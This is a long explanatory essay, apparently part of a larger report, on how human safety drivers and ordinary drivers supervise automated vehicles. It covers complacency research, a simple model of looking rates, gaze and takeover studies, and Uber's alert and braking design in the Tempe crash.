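In early vigilance research, participants had one thing to watch. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied people who had several tasks, one of them automated. In a flight simulation, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, which the participant was supposed to notice.

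The experimenters varied how reliable this routine was. For some participants its reliability stayed constant, while for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of the automation's failures than those with variable reliability. The experimenters interpreted this as complacency caused by steady performance. Automation that was visibly worse at some times than at others apparently kept participants checking it.

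In a second experiment, participants' only task was to monitor the system. They detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. This result separates complacency from the vigilance decrement. The people in the first experiment could evidently have detected the failures, but they had other work and gave their attention to that.

Monitoring alone went well here but badly in the simulated drives, probably in part because the hazards in the drives were visible for only a third of a second. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect signals better the longer they last, up to about four seconds.

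In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research from the seventeen years since. They found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. They linked it to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's wrong advice or to do nothing because the computer has raised no alarm. In their account, both arise from how people distribute attention, which depends on the person, the situation and the automation. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

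More hours with automation that works well are unlikely to cure complacency, because those hours are what produce it. Practice with failures is a different kind of experience, so this argument doesn't rule it out. Another remedy is to change the task. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that handing control back to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency.

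Safety drivers have no fuel to manage, but Uber's operators had to tag events on a tablet, and Vasquez also had a phone. The 1993 evidence suggests that the phone affected her monitoring of the car both by drawing her eyes away for some seconds at a time and by giving her a second task while the car appeared to be taking care of itself.

### Learned trust and the cost of looking

Trust in automation is a belief that the system will cope, whereas complacency is a way of behaving. A safety driver may trust the car completely and still watch the road because the job requires it, or distrust the car and pick up a phone anyway. Trust can also be accurate, because a driver who has seen a car handle the same junction many times has learned something true about it.

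Uneventful trips are weak evidence about rare dangerous failures. Suppose a car fails dangerously on one lap in 25. A driver would have about a one in 20 chance of completing 73 laps, the number Vasquez had driven on her route, without seeing a failure. With a failure rate of one in 100, the chance would be almost half. After 73 clean laps, such a car would seem identical to a perfect one, and the driver would learn from either that looking up is rarely worth the trouble.

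A simple model can show when looking less is reasonable. Imagine a person who divides their attention between a self-driving car and something else, such as a phone. Each look at the road costs them an amount *c*, because it interrupts the other activity. The car fails dangerously *f* times an hour, and every failure they miss costs *M*. They look at the road *n* times an hour at even intervals, so there are 3,600/*n* seconds between looks. Assume that the chance of missing a failure grows in proportion to this gap and reaches 100 percent at 20 seconds. The share of failures missed is then 180/*n*, and the total cost per hour is:

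cost = *c* × *n* + *f* × *M* × 180/*n*

More looking raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at:

*n* = √(180 × *f* × *M* / *c*)

The best rate of looking therefore rises with the square root of the failure rate and of the penalty for a miss. If failures become four times rarer, a person trying to minimize the total penalty would look half as often. The numbers below are hypothetical, and the penalties are in arbitrary points.

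| Situation | Failures per hour | Cost of a miss | Cost of a look | Best looks per hour | Gap between looks | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable car | 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 600 | 6 s | 30% |
| Car four times more reliable | 0.25 | 2,000 | 1 | 300 | 12 s | 60% |
| Reliable car, very costly miss | 0.25 | 200,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 1.2 s | 6% |
| Reliable car, very cheap look | 0.25 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 3,000 | 1.2 s | 6% |

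When the car becomes four times more reliable, the person in this example goes from missing 30 percent of failures to missing 60 percent. In an experiment they would look complacent. But they now miss 0.15 failures an hour instead of 0.3 and lose 600 points in total instead of 1,200, so by their own standards they have done nothing wrong.

If a miss is 100 times worse, the best policy is to look every 1.2 seconds, which in practice means watching the road all the time. Reducing what the driver gives up with each look by a factor of 100 has the same effect. Putting the phone away has roughly this effect, since a person with nothing else to do gives up very little by looking at the road. The model is therefore consistent with the finding that people monitor automation well when they have no competing task.

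A simple model of how often a driver should look at the road ignores that looks take time, that hazards develop at different speeds, and that drivers do not calculate when to look. Drivers also have to guess how often the car fails, and they guess lower after uneventful laps. The more serious problem in a test vehicle is that the driver alone puts up with the boredom of watching the road and gives up distractions such as television, while a pedestrian may suffer most of the harm if the driver misses a hazard. A rate of looking that is reasonable for the driver can therefore be much too low for everyone else on the street.

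### Is complacency an explanation?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki have argued that researchers must work out how an optimal operator would have monitored the system before they can call a real one complacent. On this view, an operator is complacent only if they looked less often than they should have. Counting missed failures alone cannot show this, because anyone who must divide their attention will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, as the 60 percent in the example above illustrates.

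*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* responds to this demand by calculating the best monitoring strategy for a flight simulation in which automation performs one of several tasks. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. In the calculation above, by contrast, rarer failures justify fewer looks, so the standard evidently depends on how a modeller sets up the task and its penalties.

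The flight model gave a mixed result when applied to data from earlier experiments. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, as would be expected if they were complacent. But they became more efficient over time. The model's developers considered this inconsistent with complacency as the cause, because monitoring should have got worse with experience if trust had been weakening it.

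Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel object to the word "complacency" because they regard it as a label for what happened, not an explanation. The reasoning can be circular: an investigator says that an operator missed a failure because of complacency, and the evidence for complacency is that the operator missed the failure. A reader then thinks the investigator has found a cause, and may stop looking for one.

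Supporters of the concept of complacency can answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that the experiments could have come out differently. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants monitored the automation poorly when its reliability was constant and they had competing tasks, but monitored it well when they had no other task. Because the concept applies under some conditions and not others, it does more than rename the outcome. This argument works fairly well, at least in the laboratory, but it is weaker for accident reports because nobody can rerun the trip without the driver's phone.

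The connectionist model, a computer simulation of human performance built from simple connected units, instead proposes a mechanism for the decline in attention. Its developers concede that research on complacency had lacked strong psychological theory. The simulation reproduces the basic effect and the influence of variable reliability, task complexity and returning control to the operator. A mechanism that involves neither laziness nor a bad attitude can therefore produce the pattern. This does not show that people work the same way, because a modeller who knows the findings in advance can build a model to fit them.

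Alberdi et al. (2009) take a position between the two camps. They agree that complacency often seems the natural explanation for people's errors with computer aids, but argue that many of these errors may come from complicated decisions under uncertainty. How a person uses an aid depends on the case, the person's skill and the aid's design. An investigator who accepts this would ask what the operator knew at the time and what the machine was displaying before attributing an error to complacency.

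Vigilance researchers have had a similar debate. Klein and Feltmate want them to return to identifying which kinds of task really reduce sensitivity, this time with methods that do not accidentally create the loss. They also warn that laboratory tasks often match real situations badly. Complacency researchers could use both pieces of advice, since much of their evidence comes from flight simulations and a safety driver's job is different from a pilot's.

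The standard of optimal monitoring that Moray and Inagaki ask for is easier to define for safety drivers than for pilots. A pilot has to divide attention among several legitimate tasks, and reasonable people can disagree about the best division. Uber's operators had to put watching the road first, and missing a hazard could kill someone. Under almost any weighting that includes the pedestrian's life, looking away from the road for 26.5 seconds was not optimal, so Moray and Inagaki's objection does not excuse Vasquez.

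Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism of complacency as an explanation is more serious. The NTSB's complacency explanation fits the laboratory findings reasonably well, but it could apply to a driver who trusted the car too much, one who was distracted by boredom, or one who had noticed that nobody at the company ever checked the video. The first driver might respond to warnings about overtrust, the second to a shorter or more varied shift, and the third only to supervision.

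## Where people look while the vehicle drives itself

Studies of supervision in vehicles often measure gaze or head direction, because a camera can record which way a driver is facing but nobody can observe trust or boredom directly. The studies that involve safety drivers are small, and the larger ones put ordinary drivers in test cars or simulators.

### Safety drivers in Sydney and China

Gerling Konrad and colleagues had seven people take turns as the safety driver of a sensor-equipped electric car for a total of 25 laps of a city route in Sydney. An infrared camera recorded which way the safety driver's head was facing, while the car's cameras and lidar located nearby vehicles and pedestrians. The researchers combined these records to estimate how many of the objects around the car the safety driver had faced. They focused on difficult manoeuvres, chiefly the car's turn into a busy street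 at a T-junction.

They then used a clustering algorithm, which groups similar cases, to sort the laps by attention into a "regular" group of 15 and a "low" group of 10. On regular laps, people faced about 30 to 60 percent of the vehicles the car had detected. On low-attention laps with few pedestrians around, they never faced more than 20 percent.

All seven people were in the regular group on their first lap. Four had low attention on the second lap and three on the third. Two people stayed regular throughout, and one dropped on the second lap and did not recover. If each person's low laps had fallen at random among their laps, the chance of seven regular first laps would have been only about 3 percent. So the difference between the first lap and the later ones is probably real, though attention did not keep falling from lap to lap.

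Gerling Konrad and colleagues suggest that people gained confidence in the car, but familiarity with the junction could produce the same result without making anyone less safe. The count of objects included parked cars and pedestrians on the pavement, and someone on a second lap may no longer turn towards them. The researchers did not test whether people on low-attention laps missed anything dangerous. They also used only the left-right angle of the head, so a person looking down at a phone could count as facing the road. Their method would probably have missed much of what Vasquez did on the night of the Tempe crash.

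Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China for *Work with AI and Work for AI*. The drivers had between six months and five and a half years of experience. All but two said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few said that their attention declined on long drives, and some said it increased. One said, "The more time you spend driving, the more tense you become."

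Working conditions may explain part of this. The interviewees tested on city streets, where surprises were common, and usually drove for no more than an hour before a break. They could also be hurt in a crash, and eight said their company would punish or even dismiss them over an accident. Each software update changed how the car behaved, and engineers often described the changes only roughly, so drivers could not rely on their experience with earlier versions. This may have kept them checking the car, as varying reliability kept participants checking the automation in flight simulations by Parasuraman and colleagues.

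Chu and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may not have wanted to admit neglecting their duties. Nine of the 26 had left the job and had less to lose, but even they may not have wanted to describe themselves as careless.

Even safety drivers who answer interview questions sincerely are describing their effort, which is a poor guide to performance. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton ran simulated drives in which participants rated the monitoring as demanding but missed more hazards as time went on. A safety driver could likewise find the work exhausting and still check fewer cars at a familiar junction, so the Chinese interviews and the Sydney recordings do not necessarily conflict.

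### Google's employee trials

In 2013, Google tested a highway driving system called AutoPilot on its own employees. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel but had to watch the road. According to Crider (2020), the company recruited dozens of people with long highway commutes and told them that a camera in the car would monitor them and that anyone who stopped paying attention would lose the car.

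Dave (2017) reported in *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* that videos from Google's trials showed people napping, putting on makeup and handling their phones at up to 56 mph. Business Insider reported that the car whose driver fell asleep was traveling at around 55 mph.

John Krafcik, who became the project's chief executive in 2015, said the company decided within a couple of days of the napping incident to develop only vehicles that never need a human to take over. It later argued against any handover between automation and driver. Krafcik explained that people find it hard to take control because they "have lost contextual awareness", meaning they no longer know what is going on around the car.

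The trials provide no rates of inattention. Waymo, as Google's project is now called, first showed the videos publicly in 2017, and the news reports describe only a handful of individuals. The number of participants is also unclear, since Crider's account mentions dozens, while Fortune (2016) reports that 140 employees were testing Google's cars, and they may not all have used this system. The clips do show that some participants stopped paying attention even though they knew they were on camera and could lose the car.

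Waymo's conclusion was about the product it would sell. It continued to use specialists in new cities, which suggests that it did not think the commuters' behaviour ruled out safety drivers.

Owners of cars with driver assistance report similar lapses. In interviews with Tesla drivers for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one recalled not paying attention when first using the car. Another sometimes listened to music or talked on the phone and forgot to nudge the steering wheel, which the car uses to check that someone is supervising. The car then beeped and prompted the driver to take over.

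*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) draws on interviews with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The researchers chose this group partly because its active owner communities made participants easier to find. Such interviews show which lapses occur but not how common they are. The owners who volunteer may also not be typical, since enthusiasts may trust the system more than other owners do, or understand its faults better.

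### Seeing a hazard and reacting to it

*Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that drivers who keep their eyes on the road look further ahead when the car steers than when they steer themselves, and follow each point on the road for a shorter time. The paper suggests that they have to keep checking the car's path by eye because they can't predict it from their own movements.

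This change in gaze does not necessarily make drivers slower to spot hazards. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a motion simulator at the University of Leeds. Each completed four drives of about nine minutes through a town at 30 mph, two manually and two with hands-off automation. Six times in each drive, a pedestrian walked towards the road or an oncoming car signalled a turn across the driver's path. Three of these events became real hazards, and in the other three the pedestrian or car stopped. The researchers told participants beforehand that the automation would not respond to any hazard.

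Eye-tracking glasses recorded when drivers first looked at each pedestrian or car. Automation made no significant difference to this timing in five of the six kinds of event. In the sixth, a pedestrian on the left who stopped at the kerb, drivers looked half a second earlier when the car was driving itself. Darkness delayed the first look at pedestrians on the left by roughly half a second, whether or not the automation was on.

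However, drivers reacted later with automation. When the pedestrian on the left did cross, people driving by hand began to brake or steer about 0.6 seconds before the situation became a hazard, while people using automation began about 0.4 seconds after. Across the three real hazards, drivers with automation reacted 0.6 to just over 1 second later, and a car at 30 mph travels 44 feet in a second.

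Some of the delay could come from how Lee and colleagues defined a reaction. They counted any steering movement of more than two degrees, and people driving by hand make small steering movements all the time. If the delay is real, misplaced trust in the car is unlikely to have caused it, because participants knew that the car would do nothing. Lee and colleagues suspect that giving up control breaks the usual link between eye and hand. Drivers may also have waited until they were sure before interrupting a system they had been asked to keep on.

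Nine-minute drives with a hazard about every minute give people little time to get bored. Lee and colleagues cite a 40-minute comparison by Greenlee and others of Level 2 automation and manual driving. People noticed hazards about as well overall in both conditions, but their performance declined more over the drive with automation.

### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues tested whether drivers who are watching the road will step in when they have to. They recruited 106 employees of Volvo Cars, excluding test drivers and anyone who worked on developing automation. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes while it followed another car round a test track at about 43 mph, keeping its lane and its distance almost perfectly.

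Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The participant had about three seconds before impact. An observant participant could have glimpsed the obstacle in a curve about 11 seconds earlier, before the car in front blocked it from view again.

Each of the three experiments used more precautions than the one before. In the third, half of the participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

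| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders from the car | Drivers who hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief request to supervise | None | None, because the car braked by itself |
| 16 | Two-page manual on the driver's duties and the car's limits | To watch the road | 5 |
| 30 | Half-hour course on the car's limits, with videos | To watch the road | 7 |
| 30 | The same course | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

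Participants in the first experiment paid poor attention to the road. Every participant looked away from it for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 of the 30 did so for more than eight seconds. The longest glance away was at the centre of the steering wheel and lasted 39.6 seconds, during which the car travelled nearly half a mile. One participant was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The researchers had banned phones. The people with the longest glances were looking at the scenery or the inside of the car, or had their eyes closed.

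In the second experiment, a person in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and triggered warnings according to set rules, for example after a single glance away of more than 3.4 seconds. With these warnings, no driver looked away for more than eight seconds. Five of the 16 drivers still hit the garbage bag, although all five had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds.

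Fifteen minutes earlier, these drivers had seen the car drift into the next lane, and six of the 16 had not steered it back. If the driver did nothing, the car returned to its lane after 8 to 18 seconds, which may have taught some of them that it would correct its own mistakes.

In the third experiment, the researchers explicitly told drivers that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer around them. Sixteen of the 60 drivers still crashed. Across the second and third experiments, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed, or 28 percent.

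Most of the 16 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Many of those who crashed in the two experiments said they had trusted the car or expected it to cope. In the second experiment, one driver had been about to steer but held back, believing the car would go round the garbage bag. The drivers who crashed rated their trust at 6.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. However, they gave these ratings after the event, and those who crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they had not braked.

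Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers who crashed were paying attention to the road but wrongly predicted what the car would do, which they call an expectation mismatch. They also mention inattentional blindness, in which a person looks straight at something without noticing it. This could have played a part, because four of the five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had not noticed it before the car in front swerved, although they had been looking towards it.

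In the third experiment, drivers who crashed were also more likely to have looked away. About 38 percent of them took their eyes off the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7 percent of those who avoided the obstacle. The drivers who looked away and crashed may have looked back before impact, but the paper's summary that drivers crashed "with their eyes on the conflict object" overstates how attentive they were.

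The 28 percent figure is a poor estimate of what would happen on a street. Participants knew they were in an experiment, two staff members rode with them, one as a backup safety driver, and the inflatable car did not look real. Some of those who hit the bag said a collision in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. The experiment also had no group that drove manually, so nobody knows how many of these people would have hit the obstacle if they had been driving. Most probably would not have, since the 55 drivers who intervened seem to have avoided it easily. The finding that at least some people stare at an obstacle and wait for the car to deal with it seems solid, because participants reported doing this and the video is consistent with their accounts.

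### Gaze as a measure of readiness

Gaze data can show whether a safety driver could have seen a hazard, but not whether they realised that the car would fail to deal with it. A long glance away is good evidence that a driver is unready, since nobody can respond to a pedestrian they have not seen. Looking at the road is much weaker evidence that a driver is ready, because a driver who expects the car to brake looks the same on video as one who is about to brake.

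The measure a researcher chooses also affects how attentive people seem. The second group in the Volvo experiments, which received reminders, took fewer long glances away from the road than the first group but looked away more often, about 660 times an hour instead of 570. They watched the road 82 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for the first group. The reminders made little difference to this average, but the drop in long glances is a real improvement. Someone can miss an entire emergency during one eight-second glance away, though probably not during eight one-second glances.

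It is unknown whether that improvement prevented any crashes. The only drivers without reminders were in the experiment where the car braked by itself, so there is no crash rate without reminders to compare with. Devices that detect inattention may well have prevented some collisions in the other groups, but they did not prevent them all.

Monitoring drivers' hands as well as their gaze may add little. In the second experiment, all 11 drivers who avoided the bag had grabbed the wheel in the last five seconds, and none of the five who hit it had touched the wheel in the last 15. But people reach for the wheel because they have decided to steer. When the third experiment made half the drivers hold the wheel throughout, nine of them crashed, compared with seven of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that holding the wheel helped.

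Keeping hands on the wheel could still save time once a driver has decided to act. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Hussain and others in which drivers reacted faster to silent failures with their hands on the wheel than with their hands off. Uber's rule that operators keep their hands hovering above the wheel was probably useful for the same reason, but it would not have helped an operator who was waiting for the car to brake.

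### From ordinary drivers to paid supervisors

Safety drivers ought to do better than car owners or the Volvo volunteers. They have practised with the system, supervising it is their job, and they know the vehicle is unfinished. A driver whose prototype makes mistakes every day has little chance to develop the trust that Volvo's participants acquired in half an hour of nearly flawless driving.

The interviews in China support this. Of the 26 safety drivers, 21 said they preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be correct. One said he would overrule the car the next time its decision differed from his, however often it had been right before. The drivers who crashed described nearly the opposite attitude. However, what people say they would do in an emergency is weak evidence of what they will do.

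But some of the participants in these studies were closer to safety drivers than to ordinary owners. Google's commuters were employees who had agreed to rules and knew about the camera. The participants in Volvo's third experiment had taken a course that covered the situation they would face.

One of the Chinese safety drivers explained why a course like that may not be enough. His company had told him that the radar often missed low objects, but he found it hard to use this when an obstacle suddenly appeared. He remembered the lesson only after one had startled him. Experienced safety drivers will have had more such frights than Volvo's participants, so fewer of them are likely to sit and wait. Their experience offers less protection against a failure that nobody in the company has met before.

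Safety drivers, unlike car owners, may also hesitate because an early takeover can spoil a test. One interviewee said his company wanted drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers" so that it could see how the car reacted. Another admitted that on an empty road he had occasionally let the car keep behaving strangely, out of curiosity. Both were presumably watching the road closely but holding back to see whether the car could handle the situation, as several of Volvo's drivers did before they hit the obstacle. Other companies told their drivers to take over as soon as they had any doubt.

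The glance rates of owners or volunteers can't be reliably applied to safety drivers, because those rates depend on rules, breaks, roads and the risk of losing a job. The failure to act while watching probably applies better, since it affected people who were trying to follow instructions. This failure should be rare while a prototype still makes frequent errors and more common once the car has driven for weeks without one. The Chinese interviewees mostly worked with cars that still surprised them, so they may have described the easier part of a safety driver's job.

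## Screens, alerts and the time needed to take over

A safety driver who is watching the road still has to work out what the car is about to do. A screen can help by showing what the software has detected, and a sound can prompt a driver who has looked away to look back at the road. Either one is useful only if it leaves the driver enough time to act.

### Uber's tablet

Uber mounted a tablet in the middle of the dashboard, covering Volvo's screen. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the Tempe investigation, describes a navigation screen that showed the car moving along its route. It doesn't mention any display of the pedestrians and vehicles the software had detected, or of the software's planned path.

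The tablet was therefore mainly a tool for collecting data. Uber told operators to tag events as soon as possible, if driving conditions were safe. After a takeover, the operator was supposed to press one of two icons, "Critical" or "Autonomy", if possible, and to report to a supervisor only after pulling over or finishing the route. Postponing the longer report was sensible, but the icons stayed on the screen for only 10 seconds, and a driver who has just taken over a moving car needs to look outside during that time.

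After the alert about 19 minutes before the crash, Vasquez took manual control, tagged the disengagement on the tablet and switched the ADS back on 10 seconds after taking over. To switch it on, she had to pull up a knob on the centre console and push a button behind it.

Vasquez did not use the tablet again, but its position may still have mattered. NTSB investigators found a slot just below it that could hold a phone where the driver could easily see it, although the cabin camera could not show whether Vasquez had put hers there. An operator who sometimes has to use a tablet has an innocent reason to look that way. When Uber still put two people in each car, the one in the passenger seat did the tagging on a laptop, so the driver had no such reason.

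### Displays of what the car has detected

A more informative screen could help the driver with the hardest part of the job, judging whether the car will cope. If the screen shows a box around a pedestrian and a planned path that stops short of it, the driver can expect the car to brake. If the pedestrian is missing from the screen, or the path runs through the box, the driver can take over without waiting to see whether the car brakes.

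However, the driver has to look away from the road to get this information. At 44 mph, a car travels about 65 feet during a one-second glance. The driver also has to compare the screen with the street, and a pedestrian missing from the screen is probably easier to overlook than a flashing warning.

The Tempe records suggest that, for nearly four seconds, such a screen would have shown an object to the left of the SUV's lane, a label for it that kept changing, and the software's plan to drive straight past it. An operator who saw a woman walking across the road would have had good reason to brake even without the screen, and one who studied the screen to find out why the label was changing would have lost time.

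Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, used eye-tracking glasses to measure how 34 drivers divided their gaze between the road and a screen of roughly this kind. The participants drove a simulator built around a real Peugeot, on a route that included roadworks and a traffic jam, and had no other task. A 10-inch tablet displayed the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and a rating of how well the car perceived its surroundings (excellent, medium or poor). It also had a button for switching between manual and automated driving.

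The drivers spent a larger share of their time looking at the tablet in automated driving than in manual driving, but the share spent looking outside did not differ significantly. Their gaze changed more when control passed between the car and the driver. The paper's text says that people looked at the tablet more during automated driving than during handovers, but its statistical comparisons show the opposite. According to those comparisons, the tablet's share of gaze was about five times as large during handovers and takeovers as during automated driving, and the share directed outside was about a third lower during takeovers.

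That is a bad time to be looking at a tablet. People probably looked at it because it displayed the instruction to take control. Cai and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Pipkorn and others, in which the instruments' share of drivers' gaze rose to 40 percent after a takeover alert. A spoken message or a distinctive sound would be a better way to tell a safety driver to take over, because the driver would not have to read anything.

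This experiment cannot establish whether the tablet made driving safer, because it had no group without a tablet and its results cover where people looked, not whether they spotted hazards. The simulated car was also Level 3, meaning it alerts the driver to take over when it needs help. A safety driver would need the screen most when there has been no alert, which is also when the car's rating of its own perception would be least reliable. Software that has misidentified a pedestrian may still rate its perception as excellent.

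### When Uber's cars sounded an alert

Uber's rules for alerts depended on what the software knew.

| Situation | Alert | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Planned exit from the mapped area | Before the ADS disengaged, and again at that moment if the operator had not taken over | Slowed gradually after the second alert |
| Sudden fault in a sensor or the data recording | At the moment the ADS disengaged | Returned control at once |
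| Emergency, first second | None | Held back its braking |
| Emergency after one second, if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a crash | None that the NTSB mentions | Braked as hard as the limits allowed |
| Emergency after one second, if it could not | When the second ended | Slowed gradually |
| Hazard the software had not recognised | None | Continued as planned |

In an emergency, then, the alert sounded only after the software had calculated that the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision, leaving the operator little time to respond.

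Uber delayed emergency braking because it was concerned about false alarms. The concern was reasonable, since another vehicle may hit a car that brakes hard for no reason. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode in the year and a half before the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking, so the figure only weakly supports Uber's concern. The NTSB accepted that a short delay might be technically reasonable, but concluded that Uber's braking restrictions had made testing more dangerous.

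### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a test car meets one real hazard every 10,000 miles and makes one false detection every 100 miles. If it sounds an alert for each, the driver will hear 101 alerts in 10,000 miles, and only one of them, about 1 percent, will be true, even though the software detects every real hazard.

If the software detects all *h* true hazards over some distance and also makes *f* false detections, the share of alerts that are true is *h* / (*h* + *f*). When true hazards are very rare, even a small number of false detections will outnumber them. In the example, engineers would have to make false detections 100 times rarer for half of the alerts to be true.

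A one-second check can help if most false detections disappear within a second. If the check removed 90 of the 100 false detections, one alert in 11 would be true. But at 44 mph the car travels about 65 feet in that second, almost the distance it needs to stop.

On these figures, with only one true alert in 101, false alarms are a good reason to delay automatic braking but a poor reason to delay a warning tone. If the car brakes hard at every alert, it makes 100 dangerous manoeuvres for each useful one. If it only sounds a tone, a driver averaging 30 mph hears a false alert every three hours and 20 minutes, and loses almost nothing by checking the road, which is already part of the driver's job.

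The argument changes if false detections are as common as one per mile. The driver would then hear a false alert every two minutes and a true one about once in 10,000 alerts, and would probably stop taking them seriously. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users, some of whom described sudden, harsh braking, known as "phantom braking". The researchers say this contributed to people temporarily not using the automation, and they also list false alarms among the reasons earlier research found for leaving it off. A safety driver has to keep the system on to test it, but might become slower to respond to its alerts.

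Uber later shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. The company told investigators that it had seen no increase in false alarms. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so this is weak evidence of what would have happened on a 45 mph road in Tempe.

Removing the delay alone would have made only a modest difference to the crash, because Uber also limited how quickly the ADS could increase its braking, to 5 metres per second squared in each second. At that rate, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach the 0.71 g maximum, and the ADS recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation, which is not in the NTSB's report, suggests that braking under both limits without the delay would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could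 increase.

### Hazards the software does not recognise

Software cannot alert the driver to a silent failure, which is a failure it has not recognised. A more sensitive emergency alert might not have helped at Tempe, because the software predicted for most of the time it tracked Herzberg that she would stay out of the SUV's path.

Developers can program the software to check for signs of error and alert the driver to some failures that would otherwise be silent. For example, it could sound an alert when an object's label changes several times in a few seconds. This would add false alarms, because labels presumably also change for objects that pose no danger. Such checks also detect only the kinds of error that somebody has thought of. A separate warning system, such as the Volvo equipment that Uber had switched off, can catch some of the remaining failures because it does not depend on the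 same software, but it cannot guarantee a warning either.

An alert may also come too late when the car does recognise that it needs help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two real cars in situations beyond what their steering systems could handle, and concluded that drivers would find it difficult to take over safely in the time the alerts gave them. One car gave its takeover alert an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds.

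### How long an alerted takeover takes

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the start of the alert until the human starts to drive. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports that average takeover times in different studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Some of the variation comes from inconsistent terminology, as the review notes that some studies use "reaction time" for what others call "takeover time". But much of the variation comes from differences in how urgent the situation was and what the driver was doing.

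Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!* (2013), studied drivers who had stopped paying attention altogether. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 75 mph. They told the participants the system was flawless and did not need watching unless it alerted them, and gave them a visual task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an accident in the lane, just as a tone and an icon signalled the participant to take over. Half of the participants had 5 seconds before they would reach the accident, and half had 7. The researchers excluded four people who noticed the accident because they were paying extra attention to the road.

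A comparison group drove the same route by hand without any alert. The accelerations in the table are the averages of each person's hardest braking or swerving.

| Measure | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the alert | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the alert | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Hardest acceleration after automated driving | 0.69 g | 0.58 g |
| Hardest acceleration in manual driving | 0.29 g | 0.18 g |

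People with less time reacted faster but generally less well. Three people in the 5-second group stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This mistake had no consequences because the middle lane happened to be empty.

Participants with 7 seconds to take over used some of the extra time to decide what to do, and still had about a second more than the others to do it. Yet they braked and swerved harder than people who had been driving manually and had only 5 seconds. The manual groups had only 13 people in total, but the difference was large. This suggests that drivers first touch the brake well before they understand the situation.

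Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured takeover times when there was no emergency. According to Claims Journal (2017), the 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, travelled at a simulated 70 mph with and without a distracting task. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. They took longer when they had been doing the distracting task.

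The slowest of these times probably reflect a lack of urgency more than an inability to respond faster. The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers must have expected them. A person with no hazard ahead can also finish what they are doing before taking over. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite a review which found that the median takeover took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure.

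Eriksson and Stanton advised designers to plan for the full range of takeover times instead of the average. This advice applies to Uber's alert before a planned exit from the mapped area, which the company could have sounded as early as it liked. It is harder to follow in an emergency, when the time available limits how much warning the car can give.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared average takeover times from 129 studies. People took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. They were also faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual alert or no alert. Age had no consistent effect. Takeover times varied more in studies where the average was longer.

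Based on these findings, a safety driver who follows the rules should respond faster than most research participants, because the job excludes phones and involves regular practice. Breaking the rules removes much of that advantage. Vasquez took 3 seconds to respond to the alert earlier in her trip, close to the overall average for ordinary people in experiments, but one response is not enough to judge her by.

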